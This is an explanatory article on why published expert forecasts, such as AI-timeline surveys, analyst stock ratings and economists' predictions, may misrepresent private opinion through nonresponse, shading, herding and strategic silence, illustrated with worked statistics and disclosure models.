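# Which expert forecasts get published, and how far surveys of expert disagreement can be trusted

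## How private forecasts become public and how experts' disagreement is measured

An expert forecast is a specialist's judgement about something that has not happened yet, such as next year's inflation, a company's earnings or the date by which machines will do most human jobs. Central banks, investors, governments and newspapers mostly use forecasts from surveys in which a few dozen or a few thousand specialists answer the same question. The published results give a typical answer and some indication of how much the answers differ. One example is the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968 and which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took over in 1990. Its panel has averaged about 40 forecasters since then, according to *Surveys of Professionals* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022).

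The spread of survey answers reliably reflects the spread of opinion in a profession only if respondents resemble non-respondents and say what they think. A *private forecast* is what an expert would say if the answer had no consequences for them. A *published forecast* is what the expert says where others can read it, whether named or anonymous. An employer, a client, a contract or a reputation for soundness can make the two differ. The economist Glenn Loury writes in *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason* that he is concerned less with what people believe than with the penalty for saying it. If the penalty for publishing a forecast depends on what it predicts, some forecasts will be published more often than others. This *selective disclosure* can hide the views of experts at either extreme or in the middle.

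### From a belief to a headline

A researcher might privately put a 50% chance on some new technology causing a catastrophe. For that estimate to reach a newspaper's summary of expert opinion, she has to form a view, be asked for it, agree to answer, answer truthfully, and have her answer reported. The estimate can be lost or altered at any of these five stages.

Forecasters have to turn their views into a single number. They may report the mean, the median or the most likely of the outcomes they have in mind, and, as Clements and colleagues point out, survey organisers do not tell them which to use. Two economists might both see an 80% chance that the economy grows by 2% and a 20% chance that it shrinks by 3%. If one reports the most likely outcome, 2%, and the other reports the probability-weighted average, 1%, their forecasts differ by one percentage point even though their beliefs about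 growth are identical.

The choice of which experts to survey can strongly affect the result. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed several groups about high-level machine intelligence (roughly, machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person). They thought that one group, drawn from the field of artificial general intelligence, already leaned towards expecting it. Sometimes the choice of experts matters little. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace and colleagues (2017) got a median date of 2057 from machine-learning researchers for a 50% chance of such machines. A separate survey by Walsh in the same year got 2061 from AI experts and 2065 from roboticists.

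An expert invited to take a survey may ignore the invitation, or may fill in the questionnaire but skip an awkward question, which is called *item nonresponse*. These gaps distort the results only if experts with some views are more likely to answer than experts with others. The resulting error is called *participation bias*. A low response rate, such as the 15% in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), leaves room for this bias but doesn't show that it exists. Measuring it would require the *selection ratio*, which is the response rate of people who hold a given view divided by the response rate of everyone else. A ratio of 1 means the view is represented in proportion to how many experts hold it, while a ratio of 0.2 means its holders are a fifth as likely to answer as other people.

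The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a veteran critic of AI research, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire because of his own forecast. He considered any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided, and wrote back that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire".

If the imagined researcher does answer, she may still not give her real number. *Shading* means publishing a forecast that differs from the private one, usually by moving it towards or away from the consensus. She might write 10% because colleagues who say 10% seem to keep their reputations. Concern for reputation can also move a forecast away from the consensus. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025), a theoretical paper on reputation and advice, discusses an earlier model by Levy in which an expert goes against public information to appear well informed, since people with better private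 information have more reason to go against it.

Economists who study opinion, such as Morales and Samahita, distinguish between shading, which is expressing a view that differs from one's own, and silence, which is expressing none. Silence is easier to detect, because anyone with the list of invitees can count the experts who did not answer, whereas a shaded answer looks exactly like a sincere one.

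The last step is reporting. Clements and colleagues note that the agencies that run forecaster surveys typically publish the mean or median. A median doesn't show whether anyone answered 50%. The US survey and its European Central Bank counterpart also release individual answers without names, so readers can still find the researcher's forecast there. Journalists tend to err in the opposite direction. *A Century of Pluralistic Ignorance* (Miller 2023) reviews evidence that news and social media give extreme minority views more room than their numbers warrant.

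### Two meanings of "pessimistic"

The imagined researcher is a *risk pessimist*, someone who gives a high probability to very bad outcomes. Dreyfus was a *slow-progress forecaster*, someone who expects a technology to arrive late or never. People ordinarily call both "pessimists", and confusing them does harm in discussions of AI because people often hold one view without the other. Someone who thinks the whole research programme has failed has little reason to worry about what it will produce.

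Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, warn that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. "Optimistic" is ambiguous here too. These researchers expect fast progress, but they may not expect it to end well, and some of the people most alarmed by AI are alarmed because they think it is coming soon. So if sceptics like Dreyfus decline to answer, a survey's median arrival date will be too early, but we can't infer how its median estimate of risk will change.

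A "slow" forecast is ambiguous unless the forecaster specifies what will be slow. Sarma and colleagues describe a group they call economic skeptics, who may expect very capable machines quite soon but still think that factories, regulators and office routines will delay the economic effects until the 2040s or later. If asked when AI will "arrive", the same skeptic could honestly give two dates decades apart, one for the machines and one for their economic effects.

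### Median, mean, standard deviation and quartile gap

*Measured disagreement* is the spread of the forecasts that somebody managed to collect. A few standard statistics describe it, and one example can illustrate them all.

Of 100 experts, 45 put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 40 put it at 10%, and 15 put it at 50%. The median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are ordered from lowest to highest, is 10%. The mean is (45 × 1 + 40 × 10 + 15 × 50) ÷ 100, or about 12%. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, which here is 16.5 percentage points. Squaring gives answers far from the mean much more weight, so the 15 experts at 50% account for about four-fifths of the sum of the squared distances.

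The quartile gap is the answer three-quarters of the way up the line minus the answer one-quarter of the way up. In the example, that is 10 minus 1, or 9 points. The Philadelphia Fed publishes this measure for its own survey in *Cross-Sectional Forecast Dispersion*, and its research brief *Forecast Accuracy and Forecaster Disagreement* defines disagreement that way. The measure is useful because one extreme answer cannot move it, and it can still reveal a wide split. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, experts gave the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040. The lower quartile was 30%, and the upper quartile was 81%.

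Now let some of the 100 experts fall silent, or shade.

| What the experts do | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation (points) | Quartile gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answer sincerely | 100 | 10% | 12.0% | 16.5 | 9 |
| 12 of the 15 at 50% stay silent | 88 | 1% | 6.8% | 9.2 | 9 |
| 30 of the 40 at 10% stay silent | 70 | 1% | 12.8% | 19.7 | 9 |
| 30 of the 45 at 1% stay silent | 70 | 10% | 16.6% | 17.8 | 0 |
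| 12 of the 15 at 50% write 10% instead | 100 | 10% | 7.2% | 8.7 | 9 |

If 12 of the 15 most worried experts don't answer and everyone else does, the selection ratio for the worried view is 3/15, or 0.2. The median falls from 10% to 1%, because without those 12 answers the middle one comes from the lowest group. The standard deviation nearly halves. Together, these changes make the profession look less worried and more united to outsiders than it is.

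When moderates do not respond, the measured spread grows instead of shrinking. Grace and colleagues worried in 2017 that researchers with strong views might be more likely to fill out their survey. In the third row, where 30 of the 40 moderates are missing, the standard deviation rises to 19.7 and the profession looks more polarised than it is. Nonresponse can therefore shrink or inflate measured disagreement, and the collected answers alone are not enough to tell which has happened.

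The quartile gap captures little of this. It stays at 9 points in every row but one. In that row, where 30 of the least worried experts drop out, it falls to zero while the standard deviation rises. Because two reasonable measures of disagreement can move in opposite directions on the same data, anyone who quotes only one should name it.

In the last row, the same 12 people conceal the same opinion by shading their answers instead of staying silent. The mean and standard deviation are close to their values under silence, but the median does not move and the response rate is 100%. Conversely, a very low response rate can be harmless. If four-fifths of each group stayed silent, leaving 9, 8 and 3 experts, the median, the mean and both measures of spread would match the first row exactly.

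Clements and colleagues explain that a panel's membership changes from one survey round to the next and that members sometimes skip questions. A jump in measured disagreement between two quarters may therefore only reflect a change in who answered. Clements and colleagues also describe the common practice of using disagreement as a stand-in for uncertainty when no direct measure exists. But experts can agree completely and still be as uncertain as possible, for example if all 100 of them gave an event a 50% chance.

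### Preference falsification and pluralistic ignorance

The economist Timur Kuran's term *preference falsification* means publicly expressing, because of social pressure, a preference that differs from one's private preference. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes a passage from his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies* that defines a private preference as what a person would express without social pressure. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, reviewing the book for The New Republic, takes the idea to cover beliefs as well as wants, so it applies to forecasts. Shading is a broader category that also includes exaggerating a forecast to win clients, even without social pressure.

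In Kuran's account, a speaker weighs how much they care about the outcome, what the statement will do to their reputation, and the satisfaction of saying what they really think. The outcome usually matters little when someone answers a survey, since one more answer among hundreds will hardly change policy. Respondents are then mainly weighing reputation against candour, and people differ a lot in how they balance the two.

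Sunstein raises objections that also apply to forecasting. Some people enjoy defying convention and welcome the bad reputation it brings. The private view is also not always the truer one. An expert who says 50% over a drink and 10% in a signed report may have bowed to pressure, or may have thought harder about the report. The gap shows that the setting matters, but not which number to believe. Kuran himself holds that pressure can change private opinion too, because people gradually stop thinking of ideas that nobody dares to voice. When that happens, the loss occurs at the first of the five stages, and even a perfectly confidential survey cannot recover the forecast because nobody formed it.

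*Pluralistic ignorance* occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most of the others think. Miller traces the idea to the psychologist Floyd Allport in the 1920s and recounts an early survey by Allport's student Daniel Katz. Most of the white fraternity members Katz surveyed had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but most voted to keep them out because they thought they were outnumbered. People in large groups have to guess the general opinion from the members they can see, and the most visible members are often the least typical. At Vassar College in the early 1970s, a vocal liberal minority led students to think their peers were more liberal than they were. Experts who judge the consensus in their field from its published forecasts face the same problem, and if they then shift their own forecasts towards that supposed consensus, they make the next person's guess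 less accurate.

To test for pluralistic ignorance, researchers ask people for their own view and their estimate of everyone else's, then compare the averages. *Misperceptions About Others* (Yang and Bursztyn, 2022) pooled 434 such measured perceptions and found that the errors were widespread and lopsided. But the direction of the errors varies by country. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* covered 11 countries. In seven of them, people underestimated how many of their compatriots think climate change is mainly human-caused, for example by 12 points in Brazil. In the other four they overestimated it, for example by 17 points in China.

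### What counts as evidence of withholding

An expert may say nothing simply because they are busy, so showing that experts withhold forecasts because of their content requires some evidence of their private views. Researchers usually look for this evidence in four places.

The most direct method is to ask the same question in public and in private, either of the same people or of random halves of one group. *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (Braghieri, 2024) describes such an experiment with college students. Concern for their social image made the attitudes they reported in public differ from those they reported in private. According to Orlando's account of the study, *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, public statements were 30 to 50% less informative than private ones. The subjects were students in California talking about politics, so the size of the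 effect doesn't show how large it would be among bank economists, but the same design could be used with them. Econlib describes interviews in which 88% of 1,452 students at two American universities said they had at some time pretended to hold more progressive views than their own. A single occasion would be enough for a student to say yes, and there are no public answers to compare with the private ones. A reader of the post reasonably asked whether the students might also have falsified their answers in the interviews.

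Comparing a panel of named forecasters with an anonymous one is easier, since both often exist already. Clements and colleagues say only that anonymity "may discourage" strategic answers. They are right to be cautious, because different people may join the two panels, and anonymous forecasters also have less to gain from answering carefully.

Neither comparison reveals much about people who refuse to take part. The obvious remedy is to ask them again. Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of their groups and urged them by personal email to respond, explaining that their answers would help to measure bias. Only three replied, and they were presumably the most willing of the 28. With 25 people still not answering, the follow-up could neither confirm nor rule out the suspicion that people like Dreyfus were missing.

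Other information about experts who did not reply is even weaker evidence of their views. Grace and colleagues compared the demographic details of 406 respondents with those of 399 researchers who had not responded. They could rule out a large bias due to the traits they measured, but two researchers of the same age and standing can hold very different views of the future. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) describes an expert consultation that 15 of 32 invited specialists answered. The organisers looked at what the other 17 had already written and judged their sample broadly representative. That check is nearly circular if the concern is that experts withhold some of their views, because their published work omits whatever they chose not to publish.

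Documents that come out later can reveal that people withheld or shaded their views, though sometimes long after it matters. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran argues that East Europeans who hid their dislike of communist rule misled everyone, including themselves, about how fragile it was before 1989. Some of the governments had been polling their citizens. The Czechoslovak government's bulletin on public opinion carried a standing notice that it was "not meant for the public", including the pollsters' friends and acquaintances. In February 1991 the director of a youth research institute in Leipzig handed out tables of its East German survey data at a conference, and Kuran drew on them. The great advantage of such records is that nobody prepared them for outside readers. But they still had readers, and young East Germans answering an official institute may have had their own reasons to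 be careful.

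## Stock analysts who stop covering companies they expect to do badly

Brokerage firms employ stock analysts to forecast companies' earnings and rate their shares, traditionally on a five-step scale from "strong buy" to "strong sell". An analyst who becomes pessimistic about a company can rate it a sell or stop writing about it. Companies that analysts drop still publish accounts within a year or so, and researchers can use the reported profits to see how those companies did.

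### What became of the companies that analysts dropped

Maureen McNichols and Patricia O'Brien made this comparison in *Self-Selection and Analyst Coverage* (1997), using a commercial database of analysts' reports from July 1987 to December 1994. Sun and Liu, who reused the data in *Analysts' decision on initiating or discontinuing coverage and future firm performance* (2010), report that McNichols and O'Brien drew about 30% of 1,832 eligible analysts at random. Removing duplicates left 523 analysts, who had reported on 3,774 stocks.

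The company that compiled the database had recorded and verified the stocks that analysts dropped, but had not flagged the ones they added. McNichols and O'Brien therefore counted a stock as newly added only if it first appeared in the database more than six months after the analyst did, since the analyst might already have covered an earlier one for years. They then compared the first rating of each added stock, and the last rating of each dropped one, with ratings of stocks that analysts kept covering.

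| Rating | Number | Strong buy | Buy | Hold | Sell or strong sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rating of an added stock | 4,008 | 43.8% | 24.9% | 28.9% | 2.4% |
| Later rating of a stock the analyst already covered | 7,065 | 23.7% | 25.5% | 41.2% | 9.6% |
| Last rating of a stock before the analyst dropped it | 3,663 | 22.6% | 17.0% | 49.7% | 10.7% |
| Rating of a stock the analyst went on to rate again | 7,065 | 30.6% | 26.3% | 35.3% | 7.8% |

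Analysts almost never started covering a company to tell people to sell it. Their last ratings before they dropped a company were only slightly more negative than usual. Almost nine in ten were "hold" or better, and four in ten were still recommendations to buy.

Nobody knows what rating an analyst would have given a company after dropping it. McNichols and O'Brien inferred the missing opinions from each company's return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' stake) in the next financial year. Companies that analysts had started covering did better than those they continued to cover, and companies they had dropped did worse. *The Trouble with Good News* (1997), Stanford Graduate School of Business' press release about the study, adds that companies none of the sampled analysts covered did worst of all. If analysts foresaw even part of this, the opinions they didn't publish were less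 favorable than the ones they did.

A company's bad year doesn't show that the analyst expected it. Sun and Liu partly addressed this problem by comparing dropped and kept companies that had the same rating. The dropped companies went on to earn less at every rating except "strong sell", so analysts seem to have known something that their final ratings left out. The results for share prices were more mixed.

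McNichols suggested several reasons for the pattern. Analysts want a reputation for picking winners. They also want to stay on good terms with a company's managers, who provide information and may hire the brokerage's investment bankers. And good news sells better, because any investor can buy a stock but usually only its current owners want to sell it. *Uncovering Expected Returns* (2016) similarly assumes that analysts who are short of time prefer to cover companies they expect to perform well. Under any of these motives, analysts disclose their views selectively.

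Analysts were also slower with bad news when they did publish it. The median gap between ratings was 98 days for upgrades and 127 days for downgrades. McNichols speculated that some analysts warned large fund managers by telephone before they published a downgrade.

Scherbina (2008), in *Suppressed Negative Information and Future Underperformance*, used the proportion of a company's analysts who had stopped revising their annual earnings forecasts as a measure of bad news. When the proportion was higher, earnings tended to disappoint and share prices tended to fall around the announcements.

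Analysts may also stop reporting on a company because they are busy. *The Truth of Silence* (Shi and Yang, 2024) tried to separate this explanation from pessimism using data from China, where companies have to disclose analysts' visits and only 0.13% of the 866,871 analyst reports from 2010 to 2023 were negative. Shi and Yang measured the average time since each brokerage had last reported on a company, and sorted stocks into ten groups by that average. The group with the shortest average returned 0.99 percentage points a month more than the group with the longest. The gap was 1.08 points among companies that analysts had visited since their last report, and 0.95 among the rest. Analysts who visit a company have not forgotten about it, so neglect cannot be the whole explanation. Shi and Yang accept that it may still be part of the explanation, because fewer reports also mean fewer investors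 who think of buying.

### What optimism did for an analyst's career

Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, measured whether favorable forecasts helped analysts' careers. They used earnings forecasts made by 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerages between 1983 and 2000. They had no salary data, so they tracked job moves. Each year they classified ten brokerages as high-status, choosing those with the most winners in *Institutional Investor* magazine's poll of money managers. Among analysts with at least three years' experience, about 2.7% of those at other brokerages moved up to a high-status one in a given year, and 7.8% of those at high-status brokerages moved down.

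Hong and Kubik gave each analyst two scores, averaged over three years. The accuracy score ranked her against everyone else who forecast the same company's earnings, from 100 for the smallest error to 0 for the largest. The optimism score was the share of her companies on which her forecast was above the average of the other analysts' forecasts. The average forecast was already too high, so analysts who went above it tended to be less accurate. A comparison that didn't hold accuracy fixed would therefore mix the reward for optimism with the penalty for being wrong.

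With accuracy held fixed, analysts in the most optimistic tenth were 90% more likely to move up, a yearly chance of about 5% rather than about 2.7%. They were also 38% less likely to move down. Accuracy mattered too, as the least accurate tenth were 62% more likely to move down and the most accurate tenth were 41% more likely to move up. But for an analyst at a minor brokerage who wanted to move up, optimism seems to have helped more than accuracy.

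Hong and Kubik found no significant penalty for the most pessimistic tenth of analysts, which doesn't suggest that brokerages forced out their pessimists. However, *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely to lose their jobs over forecasts far from the consensus. Most pessimists apparently missed out on the reward for optimism but weren't punished. The optimism score also covers only published forecasts, so an analyst who stops covering the companies she likes least will eventually look more optimistic without changing any forecast. Some of the apparent optimists may therefore have been pessimists who didn't publish their least favorable forecasts.

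Many critics of Wall Street blamed analysts' optimism on underwriting, in which an investment bank manages a company's sale of shares to the public and so wants investors to like them. Hong and Kubik recorded what share of each analyst's companies her employer had recently taken public as lead underwriter. The average was only 3%. For an analyst with no such companies, being in the most optimistic tenth lowered the yearly chance of moving down by 1.7 percentage points. For an analyst with 5%, it lowered the chance by about 3 points more. Accuracy mattered less for analysts who covered underwritten companies. Being in the least accurate tenth raised the chance of moving down by about 6 points for an analyst with none, and by about 4 points for one with 5%. Both differences between the two groups are significant only at the 10% level, so their size is quite uncertain.

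The stock market boom of the late 1990s had a similar effect. The penalty for being in the least accurate tenth of analysts fell from about 8 points in 1986–1995 to under 5 in 1996–2000. The reward for optimism seems to have grown, but the evidence is weaker.

Optimism also helped analysts at lower-status brokerages, few of which did much underwriting, so underwriting cannot be the only explanation. Hong and Kubik think these analysts earned trading commissions by promoting stocks in general.

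### The 2003 settlement and the rules that followed

US regulators concentrated on investment banking. In 2003 and 2004 twelve large banks accepted the Global Research Analyst Settlement, which imposed conduct and disclosure obligations to address conflicts between analysts and investment bankers (Simpson Thacher, *SEC Agrees to Terminate Remaining Undertakings Under the Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). Stock exchange and industry rules from the same period also covered other brokerages.

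Published ratings became less optimistic after the reforms. *Affiliated Mutual Funds and Analyst Optimism* reports that only 4% of recommendations on established stocks were negative from 1995 to 2001. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) reports that after the reforms optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ones became more common. The GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed the research and came to a similarly favourable view. However, many brokerages replaced their five-step rating scale with a three-step one at the same time, so part of the change may come from the new labels.

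Analysts' career incentives remained after the settlement. *Career concerns of banking analysts* examines analysts who cover banks and might one day want to work for one. Their first forecast of the year for a bank that could hire them was relatively optimistic, and their last was relatively pessimistic, which would give the bank an easy target to beat. This pattern grew stronger after the settlement, and the analysts who followed it most closely were more likely to move to a more prestigious bank.

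These findings all concern published forecasts and ratings. If "sell" became easier to write, analysts may have dropped fewer disappointing companies, but a count of published ratings can't show this because a dropped company has no rating. In December 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, agreed to terminate what remained of the settlement, saying that other rules had largely superseded it. FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, reports that the court has approved the termination.

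### Why silence does not expose the pessimist

If analysts stop covering companies they expect to do badly, investors ought to treat missing coverage as a "sell" rating. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed when this would work. In its model, a salesman knows several facts about his product. He can withhold any of them but cannot lie, and the buyer can tell when he is withholding something. The buyer then assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman does best by revealing everything. Sanford Grossman published the same argument in the same year.

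Economists call this *unravelling*, and Smith illustrates it with students' grades in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and only students with at least 3.8 reveal theirs. An employer will assume that the rest average 2.9. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 then do better by revealing their grades, which lowers the average of those who still don't to 2.45. This repeats until only students at the very bottom have nothing to gain by revealing theirs.

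Company managers sometimes withhold forecasts even when they contain no trade secrets. Dye (1985) tried to explain why in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. In his model, as Smith presents it, some managers have no forecast and cannot prove it, so managers with bad news can stay silent and appear to have no forecast either.

The same model can be applied to 1,000 experts on a company. Half have no forecast. The other half each have one, spread evenly from 0 (terrible) to 1 (excellent), and all of them want the public to think well of the company. An expert publishes if her forecast is higher than what the public would assume from her silence. Call the cut-off T. The silent group then contains the uninformed half, whose companies are worth 0.5 on average, plus a fraction T of the informed half, whose forecasts average T/2. The average for the whole group is

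(½ × ½ + ½T × ½T) ÷ (½ + ½T).

An expert exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way, so this average must equal T. That simplifies to T² + 2T − 1 = 0, which gives T = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

Of the 500 experts with a forecast, the 207 most pessimistic stay silent and 293 publish. The published forecasts have an average of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.17, compared with 0.5 and 0.29 for all 500. An outsider would think the experts were more optimistic and agreed more than they do. The public rates a silent expert at 0.41, even one whose real forecast is 0.05. Part of this gain comes from the uninformed experts, whom the public now rates at 0.41 instead of 0.5.

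The result depends on how many experts really have nothing to report.

| Experts with no forecast | Cut-off below which informed experts stay silent | Share of silent experts who are hiding a forecast | Average published forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.24 | 68% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.49 | 5% | 0.74 |

As the share of experts with no forecast grows, a larger share of those who have one withhold it, yet any given silent expert is less likely to be withholding one. When nine-tenths of experts have no forecast, nearly half of the rest keep quiet, but 95% of the silent experts have no forecast to withhold.

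Pessimists can hide by staying silent because silence can also have an innocent explanation. Smith also presents a model by Robert Verrecchia in which everyone has a forecast but publishing it has a fixed cost. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the cost is 0.1, everyone with a value below 0.2 stays silent. Silence in this model reveals that someone is pessimistic, but not how pessimistic they are.

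Stock analysts can stop covering a company for many reasons other than expecting it to do badly. The average analyst in Hong and Kubik's data followed about nine companies out of more than 8,000, and about a quarter of her list was new each year. Sun and Liu note that investors learn only after a delay that an analyst has dropped a company. Investors also seem less suspicious than the public in Dye's model, who would mark down a company's shares as soon as they noticed the silence. If real investors did that, silence could not predict later returns, but it did in studies by Scherbina and by Shi and Yang.

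Smith points out, though, that managers disclose bad news more often than these models predict, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits. Smith also questions how a company could have no useful information about its own earnings, so ignorance is a poor excuse for a manager who stays silent.

### Experts who are not selling anything

Dye's model assumes that everyone with a forecast wants the public to believe the same thing. This is reasonable for managers who want a high share price, or for employees who own shares. It is much less reasonable for university researchers asked about a recession or a new technology, because some would like the public to be more worried and others less.

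Suppose that in the example half of the informed experts want a high public estimate, half want a low one, and nobody can tell which is which. By symmetry, the public will assume that anyone who stays silent has a forecast of 0.5. The first group publishes forecasts above 0.5 and the second publishes forecasts below it. Half of the informed experts still withhold their forecasts for strategic reasons, but the published forecasts have the correct average and spread. Even widespread withholding can therefore leave the published forecasts unbiased if the motives balance. If they don't, the bias can go either way.

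One expert can also face pressure from both sides. Smith mentions a model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which a company wants to impress investors without attracting a rival. In some versions, the company reveals only middling news. A scientist may similarly fear looking complacent to one audience and alarmist to another. If many scientists do, the missing forecasts will be at both extremes.

The models also assume that analysts don't lie, which is a strong assumption about opinions. Analysts can shade their forecasts, but the company's accounts soon show who was wrong, and Hong and Kubik found that the least accurate analysts had worse careers. Staying silent is therefore safer for them than publishing a false number. A forecast about 2050 can't be checked for decades, so an expert who wants to avoid trouble can shade it at little risk. Long-range forecasters probably shade more and stay silent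 less than stock analysts do, which makes response rates a less reliable way to detect whether they are withholding their views.

Unravelling also happens only if the audience notices who is silent. In an anonymous survey, the public never learns who declined, so experts don't have to answer to avoid suspicion. But they also have much less reason to hide their forecasts. An expert who ignores such a survey is more likely to be busy, or to dislike the questions as Dreyfus did, than to be concealing a forecast, though the results can still be biased.

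## Economic forecasters who publish under their names and those who answer anonymously

Economists who predict growth and inflation have answered both named and anonymous surveys for decades. *Business Week* used to print economists' predictions under their names in its year-end issue. The *Wall Street Journal* has printed the names and employers of its own panel since 1981. *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a monthly newsletter, collects forecasts from firms that want public exposure. The Survey of Professional Forecasters posts a partial list of its members but doesn't reveal who predicted what. Its members have less to gain or lose from any single forecast, so comparing their forecasts with those of the named panels might show how much attaching names affects what economists predict.

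Economists who take part in named surveys can gain publicity. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) describes how *Business Week* ran an article, with a photograph, about the economist whose forecast had been the most accurate the year before. Blue Chip's publisher held an annual dinner for its most accurate forecaster. Reporters had good reason not to embarrass the least accurate forecasters, who might have stopped taking part. An unusual forecast could therefore attract a lot of attention if it came true and little if it didn't. But economists who need to look competent to an employer may prefer to stay close to the consensus, so that if they are wrong, most others are too.

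### Why a forecaster might copy the others

David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein explained why people follow the crowd in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990). Their model is about managers choosing investments, but it also applies to forecasters. Suppose that half of all economists are able, and that nobody, including the economists themselves, knows which half. Growth is equally likely to rise or fall. The able economists all see the same signal, which is right 80% of the time. The others are in effect guessing at random. Anna announces her forecast, and then Ben announces his. Once the growth figures come out, the public works out how likely Ben is to be one of the able economists.

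| Outcome | Chance that Ben is able |
|---|---|
| Anna and Ben are both right | 65% |
| Ben is right and Anna is wrong | 53% |
| Anna and Ben are both wrong | 46% |
| Anna is right and Ben is wrong | 13% |

Being wrong with Anna harms Ben's reputation much less than being wrong alone, because able economists make the same mistakes. Suppose Anna has predicted a rise and Ben's own sign points to a fall. The two signs cancel out, so Ben thinks a rise and a fall are equally likely. If he predicts a fall, his rating is equally likely to end up at 53% or 13%, an average of 33%. If he copies Anna, the average is about 56%. The public may eventually realise that Ben would have copied Anna anyway and stop giving him credit for agreeing, but his rating then stays at 50%, which is still better than 33%. So Ben copies Anna, and the public never learns that his information pointed the other way.

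Ben gains by copying only if able economists tend to make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, his rating would depend only on whether he was right.

Economists may also agree because they learn from one another. Laster and colleagues point out that this makes their forecasts more accurate, whereas copying others only to look well informed makes them less accurate. A tight cluster of forecasts is therefore not, by itself, evidence of shading.

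Hong, Kubik and Solomon also found that inexperienced stock analysts, who risk their jobs by straying from the consensus, stay closer to it than experienced ones do.

### Why a forecaster might stand out

Laster and colleagues modelled the opposite temptation, assuming that all economists have the same information and agree on the odds. Employers reward both accuracy and publicity. Only forecasters who get the figure exactly right receive publicity, and they share it if there are several.

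Suppose that 100 economists all see a 40% chance of 2% growth, a 20% chance each of 1% and 3%, and a 10% chance each of 0% and 4%. If their employers care only about accuracy, all 100 predict 2%, but if employers care only about publicity, some economists will switch. An economist who predicts 2% along with everyone else has a 40% chance of being right and getting a hundredth of the attention. One who switches to 4% has a 10% chance of being right and getting all of it, so the expected reward is 25 times as large. Economists keep switching until every forecast offers the same expected reward, which happens when 40 predict 2%, 20 each predict 1% and 3%, and 10 each predict 0% and 4%.

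The published forecasts then have a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points, although the economists all agree. The forecasts still average 2%, because if too many economists predicted high growth, a low forecast would offer a better chance of winning alone, and some would switch to one. Publicity can therefore create measured disagreement without biasing the consensus, at least when the odds are symmetrical.

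Most employers want some of both. In that case the forecasts bunch more tightly around 2%, and the economists whose employers care most about publicity make the forecasts furthest from 2%.

### How each incentive changes the numbers

Real forecasters also have information of their own. In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen analysed both incentives in a model that allows for this. Everyone starts with the same estimate of growth, μ, and each economist also has a private signal, s, such as the result of her own research. Both have errors that follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The precision of each is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Call the precision of the shared estimate ν and that of the private signal τ. An honest forecast is the average of the two, weighted by precision:

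honest forecast = (νμ + τs) ÷ (ν + τ)

Suppose the shared estimate is 2%, an economist's private signal is 4%, and each has a typical error (standard deviation) of 1 percentage point. Both then have a precision of 1, so each gets half the weight and her honest forecast is 3%.

Now suppose she wants to look skilled to an audience that assumes forecasts are honest. The audience infers her signal from her forecast and, when the growth figure comes out, judges her by how close that signal was to the figure. She expects growth of 3%, so she wants people to believe her signal was 3%. An honest economist with that signal would publish 2.5%, so she publishes 2.5%. The weight on her private signal has fallen from a half to a quarter. In general, it falls from w to w², where w is the honest weight, τ ÷ (ν + τ).

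In a contest with many entrants, she instead tries to maximize her chance of being exactly right divided by the number of rivals who would also be right. Moving slightly above 3% barely lowers her chance of being right, because a bell curve is almost flat at its peak, and it takes her further from the crowd around 2%. She stops moving when the drop in that chance outweighs the benefit of fewer rivals. If everyone reasons this way, the weight C that each puts on her own signal solves νC² + τC − τ = 0. With equal precisions, C is about 0.62, and she publishes 3.24%.

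The size of both effects depends on how accurate the private signals are. In the table, the shared estimate always has a typical error of 1 point, and the spread is the standard deviation of the published forecasts in a large panel.

| Typical error of private signals (points) | Weight if honest | Weight if seeking reputation | Weight in a contest | Spread if honest | Spread if seeking reputation | Spread in a contest |
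|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.78 |

Contests and concern for reputation have little effect on the spread of forecasts when economists have good private information. But when that information is poor, a contest nearly doubles the spread and concern for reputation cuts it by four-fifths, so the distortion is largest on questions that nobody knows much about.

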